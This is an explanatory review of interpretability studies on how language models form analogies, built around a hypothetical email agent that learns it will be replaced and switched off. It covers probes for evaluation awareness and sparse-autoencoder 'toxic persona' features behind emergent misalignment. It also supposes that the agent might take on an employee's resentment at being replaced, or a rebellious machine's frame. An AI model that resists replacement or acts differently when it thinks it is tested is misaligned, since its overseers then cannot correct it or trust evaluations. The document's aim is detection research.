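Lee and colleagues took their stories from *StoryAnalogy* (Cheng, Qiu and colleagues, 2023). Cheng and colleagues had a language model write pairs of very short stories. Crowd workers rated each pair from 0 to 3 for similarity of subjects and topics, and separately for similarity of relations. The 360 multiple-choice questions use only pairs that scored below 1 for subjects and above 2 for relations. In one source story, acid in rainwater breaks down rock, and plants grow in the rock. In the analogous story, salty ocean water erodes metal, and corals thrive on the metal.

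Each question also had three wrong answers. Two were random stories, and the third was a *distractor* with nouns similar to the source's. In the distractor for the rainwater story, the roots of growing plants break up rock and plant acids dissolve it. Models from 2023 often chose the distractor. GPT-3.5 did so 56% of the time and chose the right answer 37% of the time, while people chose the right answer 86% of the time.

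Lee and colleagues removed the random stories, so the model chose between the analogous story and the distractor. They asked each question twice, with the answers in both orders, and counted it as correct only if the model was right both times. A model that guessed at random each time would get 25% of the questions right, and one that always chose the first answer would get none right. Qwen2.5-14B got 197 of the 360 questions right (55%), Gemma-2-9B got 219 (61%) and Llama-2-13B got 150 (42%).

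When Qwen2.5-14B answered correctly, the source had a higher alignment score with the analogous story than with the distractor, and the gap was largest in the middle layers. When it answered wrongly, the distractor scored higher in most layers, and the analogous story scored only slightly higher in the middle ones. In one example, the mutual best matches included "water" with "air" and "house" with "lungs".

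Shared words can't easily explain the result for correct answers. A word usually has similar activations in two stories about the same subject, so the shared nouns should have raised the distractor's score. Grammar is a more plausible alternative explanation. Khojasteh and colleagues found that the right answers to these questions often have the same grammatical form as the source, as when a judge "made a sentence for the crime" and a doctor "made a diagnosis of the disease". In a preliminary test, the researchers represented each story as a graph of its sentences' meanings and chose the answer with the most similar graph. This method picked the right answer from four options about 60% of the time, which they took as a sign that the questions rely heavily on grammatical similarity. Activations encode grammatical roles as well as meanings, so "crime" and "disease" might match because they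 occupy the same place in similar sentences. Rewriting the analogous stories with different sentence structures and measuring the score again would test this.

Khojasteh and colleagues' main experiment shows how much an alignment depends on how the events are described. They had Qwen3-8B divide each story into events, then used a simple embedding model to match the events of two stories one to one. With the events in their original wording, this method chose the right answer 17% of the time, below the 25% expected from guessing. They then had Qwen3-8B describe each event more generally, so that "Johnny had too many projects" became "tasks workload", with the label "struggle". Matching on the general descriptions and labels together raised accuracy to 46%. The best result from prompting Qwen3-8B to match the stories itself was 41%. Since the matching procedure was the same for the original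 and general descriptions, the improvement supports Hofstadter and Mitchell's view that finding the right description is a large part of lining up two situations.

The evidence from the alignment score is also correlational, because Lee and colleagues did not alter the alignment between stories to see whether the model's choice changed. Some questions might have clearer parallels, which would raise the score and also make the answer easier to find by some means other than alignment. Studying questions that a model answered correctly in one order and wrongly in the other would reduce this problem, since the stories are the same in both orders. A stronger test would swap the employee's and successor's activations in the source story and check whether the model then chose a story with the roles reversed.

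Two stories can also align without the model comparing them. In these models, a token takes in information only from earlier tokens, so if the source story comes first in the prompt, the model computes the source story's activations without any information about the candidates. A high score could mean that attention heads brought information about the source into the candidate story, or that the model represents both stories in similar terms. Recalculating the score with each story in a separate prompt would help distinguish these explanations, because any remaining alignment could not have come from a comparison.

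### What the story probe could have learned

Lee and colleagues also trained linear probes to tell analogous stories from distractors. They gave the model a source story with either its analogous story or its distractor, and recorded the output of every attention head at the last token. The probes used these outputs to classify which kind of pair the model had processed. On held-out pairs, accuracy averaged 82.9% across layers 20 to 30 of Qwen2.5-14B, compared with 50% for guessing. Accuracy was lower in the early layers, so the information seems to build up as the model processes the text.

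This is high for a model that answered only 55% of the questions correctly under the stricter rule, but the probe may not have needed any information about relations. Cheng and colleagues selected distractors that share nouns with the source and analogous stories that have different subjects, so a probe could score well by learning that the story about the same subject is the distractor. Lee and colleagues don't report how well a classifier based on word overlap would do, so it isn't clear how much of the 82.9% reflects structure.

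The collection already contains the stories needed for a better test. It has the random stories that Lee and colleagues removed, as well as pairs that are similar in both subject and relations. A probe trained on the original two kinds of pair should treat the other two differently depending on what it has learned:

| Second story | Similar relations? | Similar nouns? | Probe that learned structure | Probe that learned word overlap |
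|---|---|---|---|---|
| Analogous story | Yes | No | Analogy | Analogy |
| Distractor | No | Yes | Not an analogy | Not an analogy |
| Random story | No | No | Not an analogy | Analogy |
| Similar story on the same subject | Yes | Yes | Analogy | Not an analogy |

The same problem would affect a probe for the email agent's source. If the training examples of handovers were all set in offices and those of rebellion were all set on spaceships, the probe could learn to detect offices instead of handovers.

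### Proverbs and sermons

*When Models Know More Than They Say* (McGovern, Craig and colleagues, 2026) compares what a probe can find in a model's activations with the model's answers when prompted. In the narrative task, one of two in the paper, two stories count as analogous if crowd workers wrote them to illustrate the same proverb. For "hindsight is always twenty-twenty", a story about a new CEO who makes a costly bid for a startup is analogous to one about someone who burns a turkey by using too much oil. A story about another new CEO, who plans a laptop redesign carefully, is a distractor.

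The rhetorical task uses 80 Latin sermons by Augustine of Hippo, in which an expert marked parallel phrases. One set, in translation, includes "health might be wounded" and "life might die". Both tasks require ranking candidates by how well they match a given story or phrase, called the anchor.

McGovern and colleagues scored the rankings by *mean average precision*. For one anchor, the calculation goes down the ranked list, stops at each true match, and notes what fraction of the candidates so far are true matches. The average of these fractions is the average precision. If a list has two true matches and a model ranks them first and fourth, the result is:

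(1/1 + 2/4) / 2 = 0.75

Mean average precision is the mean of the average precision scores for all anchors. A perfect ranking scores 1, and a random ranking's score depends on how many true matches are in the list.

The probes were small networks trained on activations from Llama 3.2 1B. For the prompted results, each model rated 20 candidates from 0 to 10.

| Task | Llama, probed | Llama, prompted | GPT-5.2, prompted | Claude Opus 4.5, prompted |
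|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrative | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| Rhetorical | 0.93 | 0.17–0.18 | 0.90 | 0.91 |

On the narrative task, the probe did no better than the prompted Llama models, and both were far behind GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. McGovern and colleagues conclude that the small models encode narrative analogies only weakly. Even that may overstate the result, because the prompted Llama models rated a true match above a wrong candidate only 45–49% of the time, and guessing would give 50%. The paper doesn't state how many true matches each list contained, but if 5 of the 20 candidates were true matches, a random ranking would also score about 0.35 on average.

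The higher scores of GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 show that they can recognize stories with a common message, but not that they matched the parts of the stories. Khojasteh and colleagues examined the same collection and found that some pairs share only an outcome, while others illustrate a proverb through opposite events, such as stories about faithful and unfaithful children. They also found that, on pairs with surface similarity, Qwen3-8B chose correctly 88% of the time when asked to infer each story's message and 52% when asked to match the events. A model can therefore find the right story without being able to map its parts well onto the other story. For example, it could read the IT manager's note as "a story about being replaced" without assigning anyone a role.

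The probe's high score on the rhetorical task is weaker evidence of hidden knowledge than it seems, because the distance between phrases could also explain it. The probe scored 0.93, while the same small model scored 0.18 when prompted. McGovern and colleagues interpret this as a gap between what the model knows and what it can do. But they also tested a method that used only the number of tokens between two phrases, and it scored 0.98. Augustine's parallel phrases are usually close together, and the wrong candidates came from elsewhere in the same sermon, so a method could score very well by choosing the nearest phrases.

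The probe may have relied on distance too. McGovern and colleagues ran each whole sermon through the model and then extracted the activations for each phrase, which could carry information about where the phrase came in the sermon and what surrounded it. The prompts removed most of this information by presenting the candidates in random order with only 50 tokens of context. The probe that scored 0.93 could therefore use position, while the prompted model that scored 0.18 mostly couldn't. Adding the activations to distance raised the score only from 0.9843 to 0.9845.

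The prompted score is also close to 0.18, the average for a random ranking with one true match among 20 candidates. Small Llama models may have been unable to rate 20 Latin phrases in the required format, whatever their activations contained. GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 scored about 0.90 without the position information, so the wording of the phrases is enough to solve the task. A fairer probe would use activations from each phrase on its own, or wrong candidates at the same distances as the true matches. If that probe still scored far above the prompted model, the result would support the claim in the paper's title.

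Researchers outside OpenAI and Anthropic can't examine the activations of GPT-5.2 or Claude Opus 4.5, so public studies of how models line up stories have looked inside models that are much worse at the task. The better models might do it differently.

### Someone has to supply the source

All of these methods start with two situations. The alignment score needs the tokens of a source story, the story probe needs labeled pairs, and McGovern and colleagues' rankings need a list of candidates. *AnaloBench* includes a task it calls retrieval, but the model chooses the 10 most analogous stories from 200 that the researchers provide. The email agent's prompt doesn't include a second situation, so it has no second set of tokens to align.

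A researcher could add a handover story to the prompt and measure the alignment, but the story might change what the agent does, like the hint that Gick and Holyoak gave their students. A high score would also only show that the handover story fits, and the film about a rebellious machine might fit just as well.

A researcher could also run many possible source stories through the model in separate prompts, which would leave the email agent's behavior unchanged, and compare their activations with those from the agent's prompt. The researcher could then rank the stories by alignment score, perhaps after narrowing the list with a concept vector for "replaces". This would resemble MAC/FAC, with activations in place of written descriptions. The ranking could only include sources the researcher had thought of, and a story the agent never used could still come first if its activations happened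 to resemble those from the agent's prompt.

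## How training produces transfer from one domain to another

If the email agent connects its position to a staff handover, the connection comes from its weights. Nobody has a list of the connections that training has formed in a commercial model. But when researchers train a very small model on invented facts, they know every correspondence in its training data and can watch it learn the ones that were left out.

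### Two sets with the same relations

Minegishi, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Transformers*, did this with small transformers, the type of network behind current language models. Their task has 20 entities, which are meaningless symbols in two sets of 10. In the first set, every ordered pair of entities has a relation label, drawn at random from 10,000. The second set repeats the same pattern of labels, so each entity has one counterpart that plays the same role in the other set. There are three kinds of fact, shown here with parts of the email example in place of the symbols:

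| Kind of fact | What the model sees | What it must predict |
|---|---|---|
| Atomic | employee, *reports to* | line manager |
| Compositional | successor, *replaces*, *reports to* | line manager |
| Analogical | employee, *counterpart* | agent |

"Counterpart" stands for a special token that prompts the model for the matching entity. The researchers withheld a tenth of the compositional facts and a tenth of the analogical facts for testing. To answer a withheld analogical question, the model must use what it knows about how each entity relates to the others in its own set. The default version has only 10 correspondences, so each run tests just one, but the researchers also ran versions with more entities.

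Training has to include some of the correspondences between domains. When the researchers withheld 90% of them, the model never learned to supply the rest. *Learning to See Analogies* (2020) describes a similar limit in a network that learned about families with matching structures. The network couldn't learn the task without any pairings between families, but after training on pairings with other families, it could map between an English and an African family that had never been paired in training.

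### Memorizing, composing, then mapping

The small transformer, with one layer and one attention head, learned in three stages. It first memorized the training facts, then began combining known relations into new two-step facts, and only later found counterparts that had been withheld from training.

The last stage was sensitive to training settings and model size. Weight decay is a penalty that pulls weights toward zero during training. A little of it made the mapping appear sooner, while a strong penalty prevented the mapping, although the model still learned to combine relations. Models with activations 64 numbers wide almost never learned the mapping. Those with widths of 128 and 256 often did, but learning it was harder again at 512. Deeper models also did worse, but Minegishi and colleagues found that a different learning rate fixed this, so these results don't show that larger models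 are bad at analogy.

The number of relation labels mattered too. The model never learned the mapping with 100 labels, and with 1,000 it learned the mapping but later lost it. The researchers think this is because a model needs varied relations to tell entities apart by their roles.

The model may have relied on nearly unique labels to find corresponding entities. Each set has 90 links between entities. With 10,000 labels, nearly every link in a set has its own label, so the label alone narrows the answer to one entity and its counterpart. With 100 labels, many links share one, and the model would have to combine several relations to work out which entities correspond. The model failed at this harder version, which is closer to what structure-mapping theory means by alignment. Ordinary language resembles the harder version because relations such as "replaces" occur in many situations.

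### Dirichlet energy and vector addition

To see what changed inside the model, the researchers measured how close matched entities were to each other. *Dirichlet energy* adds up the squared distances between them:

E = Σ A_ij × ‖h_i − h_j‖²

Here h_i is the vector for entity i, and A_ij is 1 if entities i and j are counterparts and 0 otherwise. Suppose that "employee" is at (1, 0) and "keys" at (0, 2). The table gives the energy for four invented positions of their counterparts, counting each pair once:

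| Agent | Mailbox | Energy | Step from employee to agent | Step from keys to mailbox |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (4, 4) | (3, −2) | 25 + 25 = 50 | (3, 4) | (3, −4) |
| (4, 4) | (3, 6) | 25 + 25 = 50 | (3, 4) | (3, 4) |
| (1, 1) | (1, 2) | 1 + 1 = 2 | (0, 1) | (1, 0) |
| (2, 0) | (1, 2) | 1 + 1 = 2 | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |

Low energy means that counterparts are close together. They can be close without the same step leading from each entity to its counterpart, as in the third row, and energy can be high even when the step is shared, as in the second. Energy also depends on scale, since doubling every vector quadruples it. Lepori, Linzen and colleagues (2026) correct for this in their experiments in *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context* by dividing the energy by the total over all pairs.

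In the small transformer, the energy fell substantially before the model began to find withheld counterparts. The energy rose again when the model with 1,000 labels lost this ability.

The model then has to get from an entity to its counterpart. Its input is the entity followed by the mapping token. The attention head copies information about the entity to the position of the mapping token, where the network adds it to the token's own vector. If the same step separates every matched pair, and the mapping token's vector *f* equals that step, the sum lands near the right answer:

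counterpart ≈ entity + *f*

This is the same parallelogram, with a learned token supplying the step. Two measurements support this account. Attention from the mapping token to the entity tended to increase before the model's answers improved. As the answers improved, *f* also aligned more closely with the step from entity to counterpart. In *On the Geometry of Analogical Reasoning in Latent Space*, Dats (2026) built a shared step directly into a network for visual puzzles by averaging the differences between the example pairs. Dats found that this network generalized better than networks relying on attention.

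Minegishi and colleagues acknowledge that the task is artificial. Real analogies rarely come with a token that signals a mapping is needed. In a version without one, the model received three entities from one set and two from the other, and had to supply the third. It could still learn the mapping, but less accurately. Real situations also rarely match perfectly. When the researchers replaced some of the copied labels with random ones, accuracy fell steadily, and when they removed many of the atomic facts, the model never learned the mapping. They also say that most of their evidence about the mechanism is correlational. For example, they did not move an entity's vector away from its counterpart to see whether the model then failed.

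### The same pattern across the layers of Gemma 2

A pretrained model can show a similar change within a single prompt. The researchers gave Google's Gemma 2 a puzzle with numbered entities. Entity 1 has relation *a* to entity 2 and relation *b* to entity 3, while entity 6 has relation *a* to entity 4 and relation *b* to entity 7. The model had to work out which entity corresponds to 3, given that 1 corresponds to 6. The version with 2 billion parameters gave the correct answer, 7, a probability of 74%, but removing the markers around the numbers reduced that probability to 9%.

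The researchers used the *logit lens*, which applies a model's final output step to an earlier layer to see which token would be most probable at that layer. In the 2-billion- and 9-billion-parameter versions, the energy between counterparts fell in the later layers, at about the point where the probability of 7 rose sharply. Llama models showed a similar pattern. Gemma 2 9B also showed the pattern on E-KAR, a set of 868 multiple-choice analogies in ordinary language.

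The energy could have fallen simply because attention heads copy information from preceding tokens. Both 3 and 7 come right after *b* in the prompt, so this copying would make the two more alike even if the model never compared the sets. The prompt also places 1 and 6 side by side when it matches them. In the longer puzzles, with seven entities in each set, it states six of the seven correspondences. Calculating the energy for only the unstated pair would remove the effect of the stated ones.

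This kind of copying does seem to explain a related result from Park, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *ICLR*. They arranged unrelated words on an invisible grid and gave a model a long random walk in which each word was a neighbor of the one before. The model's activations for the words came to form the same grid, and the energy between neighbors, which measures how much their activations differ, reached its minimum shortly before the model started predicting valid steps. The researchers concluded that this reorganization allowed the model to do the task.

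*In-context learning of representations can be explained by induction circuits* repeated the experiment on Llama 3.1 8B and switched off attention heads. The model normally gave about 90% of its probability to valid steps. Switching off the 32 heads that most strongly copy from the previous token reduced this to about 30%, and the grid disappeared. Switching off the 32 strongest *induction heads*, which help a model repeat whatever followed a word earlier in the text, reduced it to about 40%, but the grid remained, so the grid alone was not enough for good predictions. The post also showed that 16 random vectors form a grid after a single step of adding to each vector the average of its neighbors.

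The random walk task is easier than the puzzle about entities 3 and 7, because a model can solve it just by repeating pairs of adjacent words. The result still shows that falling energy and rising accuracy can have a common cause without one producing the other.

A model can also encode the right geometry without being able to use it. Lepori and colleagues gave four open models a random walk across a grid of words, followed by examples of a rule such as "move two squares down". On the smallest grid, the models applied the simpler rules correctly only about 40% of the time, although their activations had encoded the grid during the walk. Some exceeded 75% when the prompt listed each word's coordinates, so learning the rule was not the only difficulty. The researchers call such representations *inert*.

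*Abstract representational geometry supports inference in large language models* (2026) reports that training a model to represent distinctions in more consistent directions improved its inferences, even without a language-modeling objective. This is some evidence that the geometry of a model's representations affects its inferences, but training changes many things at once, so it is a less precise test than editing the activations of a trained model.

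### When one shared property brings another with it

Why would training move two entities together in the first place? Xu, Yan and Zhang (2026), in *Feature Resemblance*, prove an answer for a simplified one-layer transformer. They divide an analogy into premises, as in this example from their experiments:

- Similarity premises: a chair is used for resting, and a sofa is used for resting.
- Attribution premise: a sofa is furniture.
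- Conclusion: a chair is furniture.

Training includes the premises but not the conclusion. Early in training, the model must learn to answer "resting" for both "chair" and "sofa", so the weight updates push their internal vectors in the same direction. If the model is wide enough and is trained on the similarity premises often enough, the cosine similarity between the two vectors approaches 1. Whatever the next layer learns about the sofa then applies to the chair as well.

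Suppose "sofa" ends up at (1, 0) and the next layer learns to score "furniture" as 10 times the first number. The sofa scores 10. A chair at (0.95, 0.31) scores 9.5 without any training on the fact that a chair is furniture, whereas a chair at (0, 1) would score 0.

The order of training matters because the vectors have to align before the property can transfer between them. The proof covers three schedules. Transfer occurs when the model trains on all the premises together, or when it learns the similarity premises first and the attribution premise afterward. It fails when the model first learns "a chair is used for resting" and "a sofa is furniture", and learns "a sofa is used for resting" last. Nothing in the first phase pushes the vectors for "chair" and "sofa" together, and the model later learns the last fact without moving them, so its conclusions are no better than guesses.

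The proof makes this failure easier to obtain, because it freezes the layer that produces the vectors after the first phase. But the effect also appeared when Xu and colleagues trained all the weights throughout. GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, drew the right conclusion 100% of the time under the first two schedules and 0.7% of the time under the third. Larger pretrained models, fine-tuned on facts like those about the chair, showed a smaller difference:

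| Model | All premises together | Attribution last | Similarity last |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-1B | 73% | 86% | 53% |
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | 85% | 72% | 33% |
| Qwen-3-8B | 84% | 75% | 34% |

These models' training before the experiment probably included text describing chairs as furniture. That may explain some of their correct answers under the last schedule, but it can't easily explain the gap between schedules.

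Vector similarity was a rough guide to whether a property transferred. Within each model, the schedule with the least similar vectors also had the lowest success rate. But Qwen-2.5-1.5B had a similarity of 0.75 when it succeeded 33% of the time, and Llama-3-1B had 0.64 when it succeeded 53% of the time, so no fixed level of similarity marks the point at which a property transfers. In Qwen-3-8B, the similarity of whole activations barely differed between schedules. The expected order appeared when the researchers kept only the strongest 20% of MLP activations at the words expressing the relation. Someone looking for an unknown source would have no expected order to help them choose which activations to keep.

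The same theory covers two-step reasoning. A model that learns "A leads to B" and "B leads to C" may fail to conclude that A leads to C, because it uses different vectors for B as an answer and B as an input. In the simplified setting, adding training examples of "B leads to B" fixes this. GPT-2 succeeded 99.7% of the time with these examples and never without them. By the same reasoning, an email agent might correctly label its situation a "handover" without applying what it knows about handovers.

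This is a looser kind of analogy than structural alignment. A chair and a sofa can share a property without having matched roles, and the theory doesn't require the property that transfers to be related to the shared one. In *Generalization or Hallucination?*, Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned five models on facts about fictitious people. When the training data said that some people who live in Paris speak French, the models inferred that another Paris resident speaks French too. But when the data happened to say that people from one place code in Java, the models tended to extend that to others from the same place without good reason.

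Huang and colleagues scored each model by how highly it ranked the expected answer among 10 candidates, where 0 is the top rank and guessing would average 4.5. Llama-3-8B averaged 0 for real links between cities and languages and between 0.6 and 1.2 for invented links. Four training examples per group could be enough to produce the effect, but Qwen-2-7B scored at chance when the researchers paired cities with the wrong languages.

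The email agent could therefore pick up both useful and harmful habits from its resemblance to office workers. If training has aligned the two because both answer mail politely, the agent might acquire an employee's habit of briefing a successor, and also an employee's resentment at being replaced. This seems most likely when a model learns in pretraining that AI agents resemble employees and is later fine-tuned on stories about employees, because transfer works when training follows that order. *Story Imprinting*, in which stories about human advisers changed how an AI assistant behaved, would fit this account.

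### Looking for the domain a new one has joined

If a new domain shares geometry with a familiar one, that might show which familiar domain the model has linked it to. A researcher could test whether "agent" lies near "employee" and "mailbox" near "keys", or whether the same vector offset connects both pairs, and then repeat the test with terms from the film about a rebellious machine. Whichever familiar domain fits better would be a candidate for the source of the model's reasoning.

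However, researchers can't use Dirichlet energy to find the correspondences, because they have to fill in the matrix A before calculating the energy. Minegishi and colleagues knew which entities matched because they had built the sets, and Xu and colleagues knew which facts they had paired.

Familiar domains may not be close together in a pretrained model. In *How Relations Impose Embedding-Space Structure*, Cowley, Lau and colleagues (2026) compared words for water, such as "icy water" and "boiling water", with temperatures in Gemma 2 2B. They computed a vector for each concept, then compared the change from one water word to another with the change between the matching temperatures, such as icy to boiling water with 1 to 100 °C. These changes were almost at right angles, with an average cosine similarity of 0.07. This means that no single vector can be added to every water word to give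 its temperature, because the matching changes would then be identical.

The two domains did have a similar arrangement. If two moves between water words were alike, the corresponding moves between temperatures tended to be alike too. The rank correlation between the two patterns was 0.62, compared with an average of 0.31 when the researchers shuffled the labels. They report a similar match for metaphors such as "argument is war". A search based on distance or on a shared step would miss these matches.

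Cowley and colleagues also chose the correspondences in advance, because trying every pairing would have taken too much computation. There are 720 ways to pair six concepts with six others and more than 3.6 million ways to pair ten with ten. A search for the email agent's source would multiply the number of pairings by the number of candidate domains. It would also produce false matches. The study counted a match as real if shuffled labels would do as well less than 5% of the time. At that threshold, about 50 out of 1,000 unrelated domains would pass by chance, even with only one pairing tested for each.

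Small models would allow a fair test of detection methods. One team could train a model on several domains with different relations, add a new domain that corresponds to one of them, and give the model to a second team without revealing which. The second team would have to identify the familiar domain and its correspondences with the new one from the activations alone. Minegishi and colleagues have already trained models on as many as five sets of entities, and their version without a mapping token would be the closest to the email agent's situation.

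## Reading an unstated source from activations

When the prompt contains only the IT manager's note, there is no second story to compare it with. A researcher can still list candidate sources and look for traces of each one in the email agent's activations, or use a method that generates candidates itself. Listed candidates can be scored and easily compared, but this approach can only find sources that someone thought to include. An open-ended method could find an unexpected source, though it could also produce one that the model didn't use.

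### Scoring a list of candidates

The closed-list method has five steps:

1. Choose the candidates, such as a staff handover, a film about a rebellious machine, and a test.
2. Write a few hundred short passages about each candidate, and pair each passage with one that has the same people, objects and length but describes something else. A passage in which an employee briefs a successor might go with one in which the same two people swap desks. Each candidate's passages should mix offices and spaceships, so that the setting doesn't give away the case.
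3. Run the model on all the passages and compute a direction for each candidate.
4. Measure how far the agent's activation points along each direction as it reads the IT manager's note.
5. Repeat the measurement on texts that share the note's topic or wording but not its situation.

The calculation in steps 3 and 4 is short:

direction = average activation on the candidate's passages − average activation on their partners, scaled to length 1

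score = activation · direction

A trained probe can replace the subtraction. It may separate the passages better, but it has more freedom to exploit accidental differences between them.

For step 5, the researcher could use ordinary office emails and a note saying that a newer printer will replace the old one this evening, after which the manager will switch the old one off. The results in the table are invented. A standard score is the number of standard deviations above the average for ordinary office emails.

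| Candidate | Raw score, IT manager's note | Standard score, IT manager's note | Standard score, printer note | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staff handover | 2.4 | 3.0 | 2.5 | 0.5 |
| Rebellious machine | 1.9 | 4.0 | 1.0 | 3.0 |
| Test | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.0 | 0.5 |

The handover has the highest raw score, but only because office emails in general score high on it. The printer note accounts for most of the remaining score, so the handover direction seems to respond mainly to words about replacement. The film is the best candidate after both controls.

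Even this result would only identify a frame. It would show that the agent's activation resembles activations from passages about rebellious machines, but not whether the IT manager corresponds to the engineer at the off switch. To test this, the researcher would need directions for roles within each case, such as "the one being replaced" and "the replacement", and to check that the right one appears at the words for each character. Reversing the roles in the note should then reverse the scores.

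### When the list is wrong

The agent may be reasoning from an eviction, with itself as the tenant and the IT manager as the landlord. Many classifiers would still pick one of the three candidates. They raise *e* to the power of each score and divide each result by the total, so scores of 1.0 for the handover, 1.5 for the film and 0.2 for the test become 32%, 53% and 15%. These percentages depend only on the differences between the scores, so they can't show that none of the candidates fits. A memo about parking with scores of 0.0, 0.5 and −0.8 would get the same percentages.

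Scoring each candidate separately against a threshold allows the answer "none of these". *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (2025) set its probes' threshold to maximize the share of real cases caught minus the share of other cases wrongly flagged. An unlisted case, such as an eviction, might still pass the threshold for the film, since both involve someone being forced out. A researcher could estimate how often this happens by removing each candidate from the list in turn and scoring passages about it for the remaining candidates.

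It is also difficult to tell when two sources are active. Suppose that the directions for the handover and the film have a cosine similarity of 0.6. An activation that contains only the film, at a strength of 3, then scores 3 for the film and 0.6 × 3 = 1.8 for the handover. The researcher can correct for this by solving for both strengths at once:

handover score = handover strength + 0.6 × film strength
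film score = 0.6 × handover strength + film strength

The correction converts scores of 1.8 and 3 to the correct strengths of 0 and 3, but it works only if every active source is on the list. It also can't distinguish an agent that blends two cases from one that uses each at a different moment. To tell these apart, the researcher would have to score each token separately instead of averaging across tokens.

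### The frame "this is a test"

Researchers have most often applied this method to a list with one entry, the frame "this is a test", because test recognition can make a model's evaluation results unreliable. Heidari and colleagues cite an Anthropic report in which an outside evaluator declined to assess a frontier model's alignment for this reason, since remarks about being tested appeared so often in the model's output.

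*Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) includes a pair of passages that differ only in the answer to a question. Both contain the question of whether a model is aware of being evaluated, and the answer is "(A)", for yes, in one and "(B)", for no, in the other. The researchers computed a probe for each of the model's 80 layers on each of six datasets, 480 in all, then tested the best one from each dataset further. They compared the probes with random directions and with simple classifiers that used only the prompt's length or its special tokens.

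Heidari and colleagues also tested a random direction as a control, and it did not separate benchmark questions from user chats the way their probe did. This shows that not just any direction would work, but the probe could still be detecting writing style, because a direction that encoded exam-like writing would also beat a random one. Some layers scored below chance, so the choice of layer matters too.

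Versions of the Olmo 3 models saved at different stages of training show that the distinction was already there after pretraining. Supervised fine-tuning then changed its direction. The cosine similarity between the directions before and after was 0.72 in the smaller model and 0.83 in the larger one. Later training left the direction almost unchanged, with similarities of at least 0.998.

A direction that works on one set of tests may fail on others. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) tested how well probes predict a marker that its model sometimes emits. The best probe had a median score of 0.661 across four benchmarks, where 0.5 is chance. Directions computed from contrasting prompts had medians between 0.45 and 0.56. One of them scored 0.931 on a single benchmark, so testing on that benchmark alone would have overstated its reliability. Activations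 from just before the model began to reason gave the best results. On two of the benchmarks, scores fell to around chance later in the reasoning.

All of these probes detect at most a frame. A researcher could use them to learn that the email agent treats the note as a test, but not whether it sees the IT manager as the examiner or as a character in the exam question.

### Features that change after fine-tuning

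Sparse autoencoders don't require a list of candidates. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, researchers at OpenAI used one to study GPT-4o before and after fine-tuning on insecure code or bad advice. Their autoencoder split activations from the middle of the network into 2.1 million features. They ran the original and fine-tuned models on 44 prompts that might draw out misaligned answers and ranked the features by how much their average activity rose after fine-tuning. They then steered the original model with each of about 1,000 features whose activity had risen, and kept the ten that produced the most misalignment without making more than 10% of answers incoherent.

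The strongest of the ten features was the "toxic persona" feature. Steering GPT-4o toward it caused misaligned answers, and steering the misaligned models away from it suppressed such answers. Among the models the team examined, the rise in this feature alone perfectly separated the misaligned models from the aligned ones. Several of the other nine concerned sarcasm, including sarcastic advice, satire, and sarcasm in fan fiction.

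These labels gave some information about what kind of misbehavior to expect. Steering with the toxic persona feature increased illegal recommendations but not factual errors, while steering with the satire feature caused factual errors. Fine-tuning on obviously wrong advice activated the "sarcasm in fiction" feature more than fine-tuning on subtly wrong advice did, and the resulting models gave more absurd answers. The evidence for this link is limited because there was only one training run per dataset. Also, no fine-tuned model's pattern of misbehavior matched that of any single feature.

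The toxic persona feature could also give early warning of misalignment. Its activity rose substantially when only 5% of the fine-tuning data was bad, while the models still scored zero for misalignment. Misalignment appeared once 25% of the health advice or 75% of the code was bad.

The team could narrow its search because it already knew which behavior it wanted to explain and had prompts that produced it. When the researchers ranked features using only the fine-tuning data, the toxic persona and three sarcasm features were still among the top 100, but they needed the known misbehavior to tell which of those 100 mattered. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* also notes that the fine-tuning was brief and narrow, which made the changes easier to find than they would be after a developer's full training.

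Comparing a model before and after fine-tuning can also detect the topic of the training data. Medical features may become more active after training on medical advice, whether the advice is good or bad. Vetter and colleagues used harmless fine-tuning for comparison, which removes this effect because the shifts common to both kinds of fine-tuning cancel out.

Researchers who start from a misaligned model may find a description of its misbehavior instead of a cause. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) addresses this by extracting its persona directions before any misaligned model exists. It compares them with the same number of random directions and includes a test to separate persona from style.

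The OpenAI features identify a character or a manner of speaking, such as a sarcastic fan-fiction narrator. This is more specific than the label "misaligned", but the study did not match any part of a story to any part of a user's question.

Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 to name only Israeli dishes, which also led it to give partisan political answers. They then looked at which features had become more active. Features related to Israel in general had risen, but those for Israeli food had not. This fits the idea that the model had learned something broad about Israel rather than a habit specific to questions about dishes. The evidence would be stronger if the food features also stayed flat on questions about food, since political questions are unlikely to activate them anyway. Betley and colleagues add that disparate features seem to contribute to the change. The analysis detected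 a topic, or at most a frame centered on one country.

The email agent isn't fine-tuned between its routine work and its reading of the IT manager's note, so researchers have no two versions of the model to compare. They could instead compare two prompts, such as the IT manager's note and the note about the printer. This would also help because, as Marks and colleagues describe, features for chatbots, such as Amazon's Alexa or computer-controlled characters in video games, are commonly active whenever a user talks to an assistant. Finding a "fictional computer" feature in the email agent would mean little if the feature was just as active while the agent sorted invoices. Marks and colleagues also suspect that features inherited from pretraining may be easier to interpret than those that form later, which would make familiar characters seem more important than they are.

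### Asking questions about an activation

An *activation oracle* is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations in ordinary language. It builds on methods like Patchscopes, which needs no such training. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained theirs on about a million examples of three kinds: questions about a model's instructions, yes-or-no questions about texts, and predictions of the words just before or after an activation. To ask a question, a researcher writes a prompt with a placeholder and adds the activation *v* to the oracle's own activation *h* at that position, scaled to match its length:

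new activation = *h* + ‖*h*‖ × *v*/‖*v*‖

For the email agent, the question to the oracle could be "What situation does this remind the model of?" The closest published test uses the game Taboo. Each of 20 models had learned to give hints about a secret word without saying it, and the prompts did not contain the word. The oracle named the right word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier interpretability method. On models with a hidden instruction in their prompts, the oracle scored 59%, compared with 52% for the best earlier method.

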